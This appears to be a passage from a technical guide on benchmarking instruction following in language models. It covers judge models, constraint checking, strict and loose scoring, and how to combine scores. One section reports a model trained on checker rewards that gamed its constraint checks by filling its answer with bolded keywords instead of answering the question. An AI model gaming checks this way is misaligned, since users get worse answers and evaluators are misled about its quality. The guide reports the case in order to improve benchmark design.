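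Judges' agreement with people also varies by genre. In Ying and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of script pairs. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which suggests that they shared a preference that the annotators didn't. A panel of these judges would probably have disagreed with the annotators on most script pairs.

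Training a model on human choices can help it agree with readers. Fein and colleagues trained small models on 43,827 pairs of older Reddit stories, and the best agreed with readers 78% of the time. In Ying and colleagues' study, one trained model scored 81.8% in English, but two closely related models scored only 56.8% and 62.5%.

A judge's results on human-written stories may not carry over to AI-written ones. Fein and colleagues had OpenAI models write new stories for 40 prompts, then used one of their trained models to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. People preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%, a modest result for a comparison between the best and worst of a large batch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance.

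### What the judge calls creativity

On the human-written stories in Tutone and colleagues' study, Kendall's τ between the judge's grades and the readers' was 0.31 for elaboration (how detailed a story was), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers' creativity grades were closely related to their grades for novelty, originality and surprise, but the judge's were most closely related to its grades for elaboration and had no correlation with its grades for surprise. A high creativity grade from this judge may therefore mean little more than that the story was detailed.

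The study used only one judge, an open-source model, and noise in the readers' grades would also lower the correlations. Still, the finding suggests that a simple way to test any judge is to add description to a dull hotel reply, without adding a joke, and check whether the reply's creativity grade rises.

Formulas did no better than the judge. The Creativity Index had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity grades. It measures how much of a text's wording is absent from a huge collection of existing text, and a reply with entirely new wording can still be unfunny.

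### Is disagreement an error or a difference of taste?

A judge model may often disagree with readers because it makes mistakes or because readers disagree with each other. If 60% of readers prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. No judge could do better without knowing who the reader was.

Training can make human graders much more consistent. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, trained 36 experts with written guidelines, and pairs of experts who graded the same texts had a kappa of 0.71. The experts in CIF-Bench's check had an apparent kappa of only 0.25. High agreement after training shows that people can learn to apply the same standard, but ordinary readers may not share it.

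Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users, then compared each ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. The researchers conclude that overall rankings don't reflect most people's preferences.

Much of this disagreement could be noise. Some users had voted only 25 times on a set of 20 models, so each model appeared in an average of 2.5 of their comparisons. Even people with identical tastes would produce different rankings from so few votes. The two rating systems also gave very different results for the same votes, which suggests that the method had a large effect. Users also asked different questions, so someone who wanted code and someone who wanted poems could prefer different models without differing in taste.

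A better test would be to show the same readers the same replies twice, some weeks apart. If readers often reverse their own choices, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging over more readers will reduce it. If they repeat their choices but differ from one another, the disagreement mostly reflects taste, and adding readers will only give a more precise average of different opinions.

Many benchmarks remove such disagreements before they test a judge. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. This makes the labels more reliable but removes texts that divide readers, and a bold joke is more likely to do that than a safe one. The labels also depend on who the readers are. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated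 and middle-aged, so a model trained on their votes learns what that group likes.

A single average doesn't show how much readers disagree. A reply averages 7 if ten readers all give it a 7, but also if five give it a 10 and five give it a 4. A win rate of 60% could mean that every reader prefers the model on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of readers prefer it every time. A benchmark designer can separate these cases by publishing the spread of readers' grades and the share of readers who disliked each reply. A hotel that answers thousands of strangers in public may be better off with a reply that everyone gives a 7 than with one that half of them love and half find rude.

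## When should an instruction be split into separate checks?

Readers may disagree about whether a reply is playful, but they can all count its words. Suppose a hotel's instruction is "Write a playful reply in at most 40 words, mention the wifi and end with 'See you soon'." A judge model could grade the whole reply at once. Alternatively, the designer could score the length, the wifi mention and the ending separately, each as met or not met, and ask the judge only about the playfulness.

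Any of the four kinds of task can come with constraints. The hotel might want the sentiment label in capitals, the topics in alphabetical order or the restatement in a single sentence.

### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length, a forbidden word or a ban on commas. A short program checks each type, so scoring takes little compute and always gives the same response the same score.

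Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three random constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model might succeed just by recognizing a familiar phrase.

By 2025, models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to its 25 constraint types. They built IFBench from 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts from real chatbot conversations. One constraint requires every nth word to be French, and another requires two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

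Newer models do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the three are effectively tied.

A model that scores well on 58 types of constraint may still fail on a 59th. Even new numbers in a familiar type can lower its score. Pyatkin and colleagues trained some models with numbers that didn't overlap with those in the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. A designer who wants to measure the general skill should therefore keep some types of constraint private, along with some of the numbers in them.

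### Should one missed constraint fail the whole response?

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses met. Zhou and colleagues call this instruction-level accuracy because they call each constraint an instruction.

Constraint-level accuracy alone doesn't show how many responses are usable. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With eight constraints, the figure drops to 43%. Real failures may not be independent. With three constraints, prompt-level accuracy is 70% if the model never misses two on the same prompt, and 90% if it always misses all three together.

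Prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy can also rank models differently. Suppose ten prompts have three constraints each. Model A meets all three on six prompts and none on the other four. Model B meets all three on three prompts and two of three on the other seven. Model A scores higher on prompt-level accuracy (60% to 30%), but Model B scores higher on constraint-level accuracy (77% to 60%).

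| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Constraint-level accuracy | 60% | 77% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 53% |

If one missed constraint makes a response useless, for example because a booking system has to read it, prompt-level accuracy is the better measure and model A is the better choice. If an employee edits every reply before sending it, model B's near misses may take less work to fix. The LiveBench benchmark averages prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. This gives some credit for near misses and rewards complete success, but readers can't work out either score from the average, so a benchmark should publish both.

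A designer can calculate constraint-level accuracy by pooling all the constraints or by averaging the share met in each response, just as with micro and example-based F1. If a model meets all nine constraints on one prompt and misses the only constraint on another, the pooled accuracy is 90% and the average over responses is 50%.

### Strict and loose checking

A program that looks for "See you soon" at the end of a reply may reject "\*\*See you soon\*\*", where the asterisks only make the text bold. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score next to the strict one. The loose program can remove the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, which gives eight versions of the response including the original. The response passes if any version meets the constraint, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict score.

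Zhou and colleagues warn that loose checking also lets some bad responses through. A 45-word reply breaks the hotel's 40-word limit, but it passes if its last line has eight words, because the program can drop that line. When a prompt has several constraints, the program picks the most favorable version of the reply separately for each one. If that last line contains the only mention of the wifi, the reply passes the length check without the line and the wifi check with it. The reply then counts as a complete success, even though no single version of it meets both constraints.

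*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" before correctly formatted data. The response fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Strict checking is better when software will use the output.

IFEval uses two kinds of checking at each of two levels, so it produces four scores. GPT-4's results from 2023 show how much these scores can differ for the same responses.

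| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| Constraint-level | 83.6% | 85.4% |

Researchers don't all report the same IFEval metric. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* gives only strict prompt-level accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four metrics. Averaging would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3%, which is 4.4 points above its strict prompt-level accuracy. A reader comparing "IFEval scores" from two papers could mistake that difference for progress.

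### Constraints that need a judge

Many requirements are hard to check with a program. For example, the hotel may want a reply that doesn't blame the guest or that sounds like a small family business. Benchmark designers usually turn these into yes-or-no questions and have a judge model answer them.

Four benchmarks show the range of designs. The sizes in the table come from *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reuses material from three of these benchmarks. The description of FollowBench comes from *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

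| Benchmark | Contents | Special feature |
|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 500 instructions, 2,250 checks | Breaks each instruction into simple questions |
| FollowBench | Constraints on content, situation, style, format and examples | Raises the difficulty level by level, so designers can see where a model starts to fail |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 instructions, 5,297 checks | Includes constraints that depend on each other, and uses programs as well as a judge |
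| AdvancedIF | 1,645 instructions, 12,442 checks | Has checks written by experts, and covers long conversations and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) |

AdvancedIF averages 7.6 checks per instruction, compared with 4.5 for InFoBench. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would fully satisfy fewer than half of AdvancedIF's instructions. Prompt-level scores therefore can't be compared between benchmarks with different numbers of checks per instruction.

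### How reliable are judges on a single constraint?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Human annotators decided whether each response met each constraint, except where a program could check it. The judges then made the same decisions. The table shows their F1 for recognizing met and violated constraints. It also shows how well they ranked the responses to each instruction by the number of constraints they marked as met (Kendall's τ). The human figures come from a separate group of annotators.

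| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violations | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The high F1 scores for met constraints are weak evidence that the judges are accurate. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would have an F1 of about 0.85, the same as Llama's.

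The two F1 columns differ partly because violations are rarer than met constraints. A judge that was right 90% of the time about both kinds would score 0.93 on met constraints and 0.82 on violations. But Gemini 3 Pro's gap is wider. Based on its scores, it recognized about 95% of met constraints but only about 60% of violations. This estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over examples instead of pooling the constraints.

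A judge that misses violations makes weak models look better than they are. If a judge passes 95% of met constraints and 40% of violated ones, a model that meets 90% of its constraints would score 89.5%, while one that meets 50% would score 67.5%, so a real difference of 40 points would shrink to 22.

Judges did better on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style or situation, where the gap between judges and people was also largest. They did worse as the list of constraints grew and as the models being tested became stronger. Letting a judge reason before answering helped; without reasoning, GLM-4.6's ranking correlation dropped from 0.42 to 0.28.

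### Is it better to judge the whole response at once?

Wen and colleagues also had judges compare two responses overall, without a list of constraints. Every general-purpose judge they tested both ways ranked responses better on average with the list, though the results for each kind of instruction are more mixed.

| Judge | Single request (list / overall) | Conversation (list / overall) | System prompt (list / overall) |
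|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.21 |

For single requests, these three judges did about as well without the list. The list helped a lot when the demands were spread over a conversation or a system prompt. One likely reason is that with a list, the judge doesn't have to find the constraints itself. Splitting an instruction is therefore most useful when a judge could easily overlook part of it, for example if the hotel told the model on Monday never to offer refunds and the guest asks for one on Thursday.

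A designer who splits an instruction into checks can give them to the judge all at once or one at a time. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet checks. GPT-4.1, reasoning before each verdict, scored 82.2% with one check at a time and 70.4% with the whole list. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%, respectively.

The comparison somewhat favors single checks, because GPT-4.1 was one of the models that helped set the correct labels by judging one check at a time. But Qwen, which had no part in that, improved by 7.5 points. The main drawback of single checks is that they need more calls to the judge. For AdvancedIF, they need 12,442 calls per tested model, compared with 1,645 for whole lists.

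Reasoning also raised judges' balanced accuracy on single checks, by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen. It made little difference in the simpler task of comparing an answer with a reference.

The choice of judge can matter more than the method. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses to CFBench, the Chinese benchmark of checkpoints. When the judges assessed the whole list at once without reasoning, the tested model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When they assessed each check separately and with reasoning, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A benchmark that switches judges should rescore every model's old responses so that they can be compared with new results.

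### What the hard cases measure

Pan and colleagues built the RubricEval benchmark to test judges. On its hard cases, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of only 56%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. GPT-4o's low score looks alarming because it has been a popular judge for instruction-following benchmarks.

However, hard cases make up a small part of an ordinary benchmark. Pan and colleagues collected 20,685 checks and had four models judge them. They discarded every check on which all four agreed, then had the models judge each remaining check on its own. If the models now agreed on a check, it went into the easy set, on which GPT-4o scored 84%. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and judged the check themselves, and it went into the hard set if those two agreed. Of the original 20,685 checks, 3,486 remained, and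 1,452 of those were in the hard set.

The method also affects the scores of particular models. o3 helped set the labels for the hard cases, so its 85% partly measures its agreement with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, but the hard set consists of checks on which it and three other models disagreed, so at least one of the four was wrong about each check when they last judged it. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 checks from both sets, so even a careful person wouldn't score close to 100%.

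A benchmark designer can learn more from how a judge's accuracy varies between kinds of check. GPT-4o correctly judged only 61% of the checks on the order of items and 67% of those on format. Programs can do many of these checks almost perfectly.

### Did the model not know, or not obey?

A model can fail in two ways when a question has a known answer and a constraint on the response. For example, a model asked to choose the capital of Australia from Sydney, Canberra and Perth, and to write it in capital letters, might choose the wrong city or fail to capitalize its answer.

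| Response | Right city | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| CANBERRA | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Yes | No |
| SYDNEY | No | Yes |
| Sydney | No | No |

Exact match gives the last three responses the same score of 0. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, show how to tell them apart without a judge. They took questions with fixed answer options from five existing datasets and added instructions that change the answer, such as to write it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the incorrect options. Because the options are fixed, a program can compute many of the likely wrong answers in advance. The program could classify about 80% of the errors as failures of knowledge, of following the instruction, or both.

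They first measured how often each model could name the letter of the right option. The next column of the table shows average scores with the added instructions.

| Model | Letter only | With an added instruction | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.52 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.36 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.03 | 10% |

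The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scores slightly below the 72-billion-parameter one on the letter-only test, but far below it with the added instructions. These models are from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

Models lose some points because the operation is hard, rather than because they ignore the instruction. For example, language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to write a word backwards. Murthy and colleagues partly control for this with instructions that shouldn't change anything, such as "add one if the answer is a number" when the answer is a word. Scores still fell by 5% to 20% compared with simply writing out the answer. The difficulty of the operation can't explain that drop, so the extra instruction itself must have distracted the models.

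IFBench separates the task from the constraint in another way. In one version of the test, the model gets a finished answer to the request and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint. A model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on this version, compared with 45.9% when it had to write the answer and meet the constraint at the same time. But starting from a finished answer doesn't always help. A model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher when it did both at once.

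Designers can also score format separately. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured how models change after further training on legal texts. They scored knowledge by accuracy and instruction following with IFEval and FollowBench. For format, they had models answer mathematics and knowledge questions in a fixed structure and measured how often a program could read the result, whether or not the answer was right.

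After training on example responses, Llama models lost 4.3% of their original score for knowledge, 13.5% for instruction following and 9.2% for format. Gemma models lost 11.3% for knowledge but only 2.9% for instruction following. A single combined score could have shown similar losses for both, even though the Llama models mainly needed improvement in instruction following and the Gemma models in knowledge.

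Designers who score format separately should still calculate accuracy over all responses, including those the scoring program couldn't read. If the program reads 80 of 100 responses and 60 are right, accuracy is 75% among the readable ones and 60% overall. The 75% may overstate the model's accuracy, because a model may be more likely to break the format on difficult questions.

### When every check passes but the answer is poor

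Training can encourage responses like DeepSeek V4 Pro's bare list of five numbers, which passed its check without answering the request. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for passing the checking programs, then asked it how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model filled its response with the keywords, repeated in bold, instead of working out the price.

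The training raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for good overall responses, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench fell to 30%. The model therefore seems to have achieved some of its original gain on constraints by making the rest of the answer worse.

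A benchmark designer can guard against this by adding the main request to the list of checks. For the flower shop, the first check would be whether the response gives the right price, and a response that failed would get no credit for its keywords. For the hotel, a judge would first decide whether the text replies to the guest at all.

Designers can also end up choosing demands that are easy to check over ones that matter more. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints sometimes seem contrived because a program has to be able to check each one. Suppose the hotel's list has six checks on length, spelling and layout and one on politeness. A neat but insulting reply would get a constraint-level score of 86%. The designer could give politeness more weight, or count the other checks only if the reply is polite.

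*VerIF* (2025) gives some evidence that programs alone also provide poor feedback for training. A model trained with both programs and a judge scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench. Without the judge, the scores were 74.7% and 59.0%. The drop was larger on CFBench, where many checks require understanding the text, but the judge's feedback also improved results on IFEval, which uses only programs for scoring.

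### Constraints that depend on one another

Simple counting assumes that constraints are independent. Suppose the hotel writes: "If the guest complains about the internet, offer a free breakfast, and put the offer in the last sentence." A model that overlooks the complaint makes no offer, so it has nothing to put in the last sentence. Separate checks for the offer and its position would count this one mistake twice. The designer could instead check the position only in replies that make an offer, and report how many replies do.

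A condition can also make a check irrelevant. If the review doesn't mention the internet, making no offer is correct, but counting the check as met would give every model a point regardless of its response. It is better to leave the check out for that review and score separately whether the model makes offers to guests who shouldn't get one.

Wen and colleagues found that judges were less reliable on sequences of steps and conditional instructions than on simple lists. In RubricEval, judges also generally had the most trouble with instructions that had this kind of logical structure. A designer can make the judge's task easier by working out in advance which branch of a condition applies to each item. For the review about failing wifi, the check then becomes "Does the reply offer a free breakfast?"

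### Why similar benchmarks disagree

Two instruction-following benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model based on Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and another based on Qwen2.5. The Tülu model scored higher on IFEval (92.2% to 87.8%), while the Qwen model scored higher on IFBench (53.7% to 44.6%), which tests new constraints. Both gaps are slightly larger than chance would normally produce. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the model that was worse at following new constraints.

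*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) reports a similar conflict for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Zou trained adapters on examples of instruction following and attached them to three models. All three models scored higher on FollowBench, but their IFBench scores fell by 1 to 3 points. In the main example, prompt-level accuracy on IFEval dropped from 25.0% to 14.3%.

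This is weak evidence that the adapters made the models worse at meeting constraints. The IFEval percentages match seven successes out of about 28 prompts before the training and four after it. The drops on IFBench are also small for a benchmark of 300 prompts. Two of the three models scored exactly 0 on FollowBench without the adapter, possibly because the scoring program couldn't read their responses. In that case, much of the apparent improvement could come from a change in format.

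Zou's more general point, that these benchmarks measure different things, still holds. One IFBench constraint requires a response to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Success on that constraint is little evidence that a model will keep a hotel's replies short and polite. The hotel would learn more by writing 50 prompts with its own constraints and reading the responses that fail.

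## Can scores from different metrics be combined into one?

A benchmark that matches metrics to tasks produces accuracies, F1 scores, judge grades and similarity scores, but most leaderboards use a single number. The usual method is to put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, as CIF-Bench does.

Scores from different metrics can mean different things even when they share a range. An accuracy of 0.5 can come from coin flips and an F1 of 0.5 from listing every topic, while a professional's restatement might score no higher than 0.5 on similarity.

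Suppose a designer tests two models on labeling reviews and restating them, and scores the first task by accuracy and the second by similarity. All the models tested so far have similarity scores between 0.30 and 0.50. The designer could use those scores as they are, or rescale them so that 0.30 becomes 0 and 0.50 becomes 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Similarity | Plain average | Similarity, rescaled | New average |
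|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

X leads on the plain average, and Y leads by a wide margin after rescaling. Both calculations are correct, but they give similarity different amounts of influence.

### Spread is a hidden weight

In the plain average, the best restatements can raise a model's total by at most 0.10 over the worst, which is half of the 0.20 range in similarity scores. If accuracies run from 0.50 to 0.90, the best labeling can raise the total by 0.20 over the worst, so accuracy has twice the influence even though the weights are equal. The imbalance in variance is larger. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10, similarity has one of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated, accuracy accounts for 80% of the variance in the average.

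*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. System A comes last on three tasks but has the best total, 16.72 against 19.61 and 20.23, because it does best on the one task where scores run from 10 to 15. Scores on the other five tasks never exceed 5.

A designer can replace hidden weights with explicit ones. *LoCoBench* (2025), a coding benchmark, rescales 17 metrics and gives the most weight to those for software engineering, on the grounds that they matter most. Readers can at least see that choice and disagree with it. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks instead of models, gives more weight to indicators that vary more after rescaling. But an indicator that varies more already has more influence. If two indicators have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.15,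 the first has twice the influence of the second with equal weights, and four times the influence with weights proportional to the standard deviations.

### Where should 0 and 1 be?

LoCoBench uses min-max scaling, the method that put Y ahead:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The weakness of this rescaling is that the lowest-scoring model on each metric sets the zero. Suppose the designer also rescales accuracy, which ranges from 0.50 to 0.90. X then averages 0.625 and Y averages 0.70. If the designer adds a poor model with an accuracy of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.10, the similarity range doubles. X's average rises to 0.75 and Y's to 0.725, so X overtakes Y although neither model has changed.

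Fixed reference points prevent this:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This rescaling is the usual correction for guessing when the floor is the chance score and the ceiling is 1. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) applies it before averaging scores on multiple-choice tasks with different numbers of options. For other tasks, a designer can measure the floor. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can work out facts about a language model by inspecting its internal numbers. Its floor is the agents' average score when they guess from the task description alone.

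That benchmark also turns negative scores into 0, which favors weak agents. An agent with no skill might score 10 points above the floor on one task and 10 below on another. Its average should be 0, but changing the negative score to 0 raises the average to 5.

For restatements, the floor could be the similarity score of a restatement of the wrong review, and the ceiling could be a professional's score. If these are 0.30 and 0.50, and the floor and ceiling for accuracy are 0.50 (chance) and 1, X averages 0.55 and Y averages 0.65 after rescaling. On similarity, Y has gone 90% of the way from a useless restatement to a professional one, as measured by this metric. But the result depends on which professional sets the ceiling, and X would lead if that person scored above 0.70.

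Reference scores can also go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each result between a lower and an upper reference score and keeps values outside that range. The upper reference was raised as stronger models appeared, so the report warns that totals are comparable only if they use the same references.

A simpler method is to divide each score by the best model's score on that benchmark. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, does this and finds that the model's gap to Google's Gemma 3 12B narrows substantially, leaving the two "effectively on par". But this method gives more weight to benchmarks where the best score is low. A 5-point gap becomes 5.6% when the best score is 90 and 16.7% when it is 30. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

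A finding is more convincing when it holds under two different methods of combining scores. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both an average score and an average rank. EngGPT2-16B-A3B leads the other Italian models on both, and its average accuracy is more than 15 percentage points higher than theirs.

Standard scores remove differences in spread altogether:

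standard score = (score − mean of all models) / standard deviation of all models

If the mean accuracy is 0.70 and the mean similarity is 0.40, with the standard deviations above, X has standard scores of 1.0 for accuracy and 0 for similarity, and Y has 0 and 1.6. Y therefore has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.5. But equal spread can be as misleading as unequal spread. If all models are equally good at a task and their scores differ only by luck, standard scores give those differences as much influence as real ones. Standard scores also change whenever the set of models changes.

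### Combining ranks

Another solution is to ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the models on each task. HELM's early leaderboards used the mean win rate:

mean win rate = comparisons won / (number of opponents × number of tasks)

A Borda count adds up each model's ranks over all tasks, and the model with the lowest sum wins. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note that the two methods always produce the same ranking.

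Colombo and colleagues recommend using the Borda count to approximate the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of models. The consensus is hard to compute because 20 models can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways. The Borda ranking takes almost no time to compute and has at most five times as many disagreements as the consensus.

To test the method, they simulated 20 systems with a known order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some of the tasks. They measured the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, which would be 50% for a random ranking. With averaged scores, this error rose above 75% after only two to five reversals, depending on how clearly the systems differed. With a Borda count over the items in each task, followed by another over the tasks, it took 10 or 11 reversals to reach that error.

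This test puts the average at a disadvantage because the reversed tasks generally had a wider spread of scores than the others, which gave them extra weight. With equal spreads, the average should also have failed only when about half the tasks were reversed. The experiment therefore mainly shows that using ranks protects against the hidden weights that unequal spreads create.

On real leaderboards, the choice of method mattered less at the top. Colombo and colleagues compared the two methods on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tasks. Both methods ranked the same system first each time, and Kendall's τ between the full rankings was 0.82 to 0.92. But the system that came third on XTREME by average score came sixth by Borda count. The methods differed far more on nine datasets of summaries, translations and other generated texts, where each item had scores from several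 metrics. On eight of the nine, averaging and two versions of the Borda count each ranked a different system first.

Ranks don't show how much better one model is than another. X and Y each win on one metric, so they tie under a Borda count. A model that wins two tasks by 0.01 and loses a third by 0.50 would rank first.

Adding a third model can also change the order of the other two. Suppose X beats Y on three of five tasks and loses to Y on the other two. A new model, Z, loses to both on the first three tasks and comes between them on the other two. X has now won 6 of its 10 comparisons and Y has won 7, so Y leads.

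Designers can't fully solve this with a better formula. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply a result from the theory of voting, Arrow's impossibility theorem, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models, no method based only on ranks can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of task rankings.
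- It puts A above B whenever every task does.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

### Do diverse benchmarks have unstable rankings?

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They rated a benchmark's diversity from 0, if all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings look random. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct labels with random ones. This should keep the order of the models on each task but move their scores closer together. They then searched for the mixture of random labels that changed the overall ranking most.

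The Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six rather different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case, 54% of its pairs of models changed order. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of its pairs changed order. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96.

For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models, then added others from the remaining four fifths. On more than half of the benchmarks, some additions moved a top model by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, possibly because they had to estimate missing scores.

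These are worst cases, and some required almost all of a task's labels to be random. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the labels, the share of changed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. Adding random labels to a task has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight, so when models rank differently on different tasks, the overall ranking depends on the tasks' weights. An instruction-following benchmark is meant to cover different tasks, so its designers can't avoid this by choosing similar ones.

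Gordienko and colleagues look for conditions under which a single ranking is sound. They put A above B if more metrics favor A, a method called pairwise majority. A new model can't change the order of A and B under this rule, but the results can form a circle. Here are three models' results on HELM's formal logic questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
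| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Ranking models by which one wins on more metrics can produce a circle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. At least one such circle appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but in 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth.

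These counts come from a search for problems, which are much rarer in a typical comparison. In groups of three to five models, pairwise majority gave a consistent order every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus time and length. Circular rankings are therefore mainly a risk when the metrics measure competing qualities.

When the models have no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the designer can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning tasks. Forty had a consistent ranking, 21 more had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that excluded at least one model.

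### Estimating an underlying ability

Item response models come from school testing. They treat each answer as evidence about an ability that the test can't observe directly. A common version for right-or-wrong items is:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. We estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from many models' answers. Because the ability estimates account for difficulty, we can compare models that answered different items.

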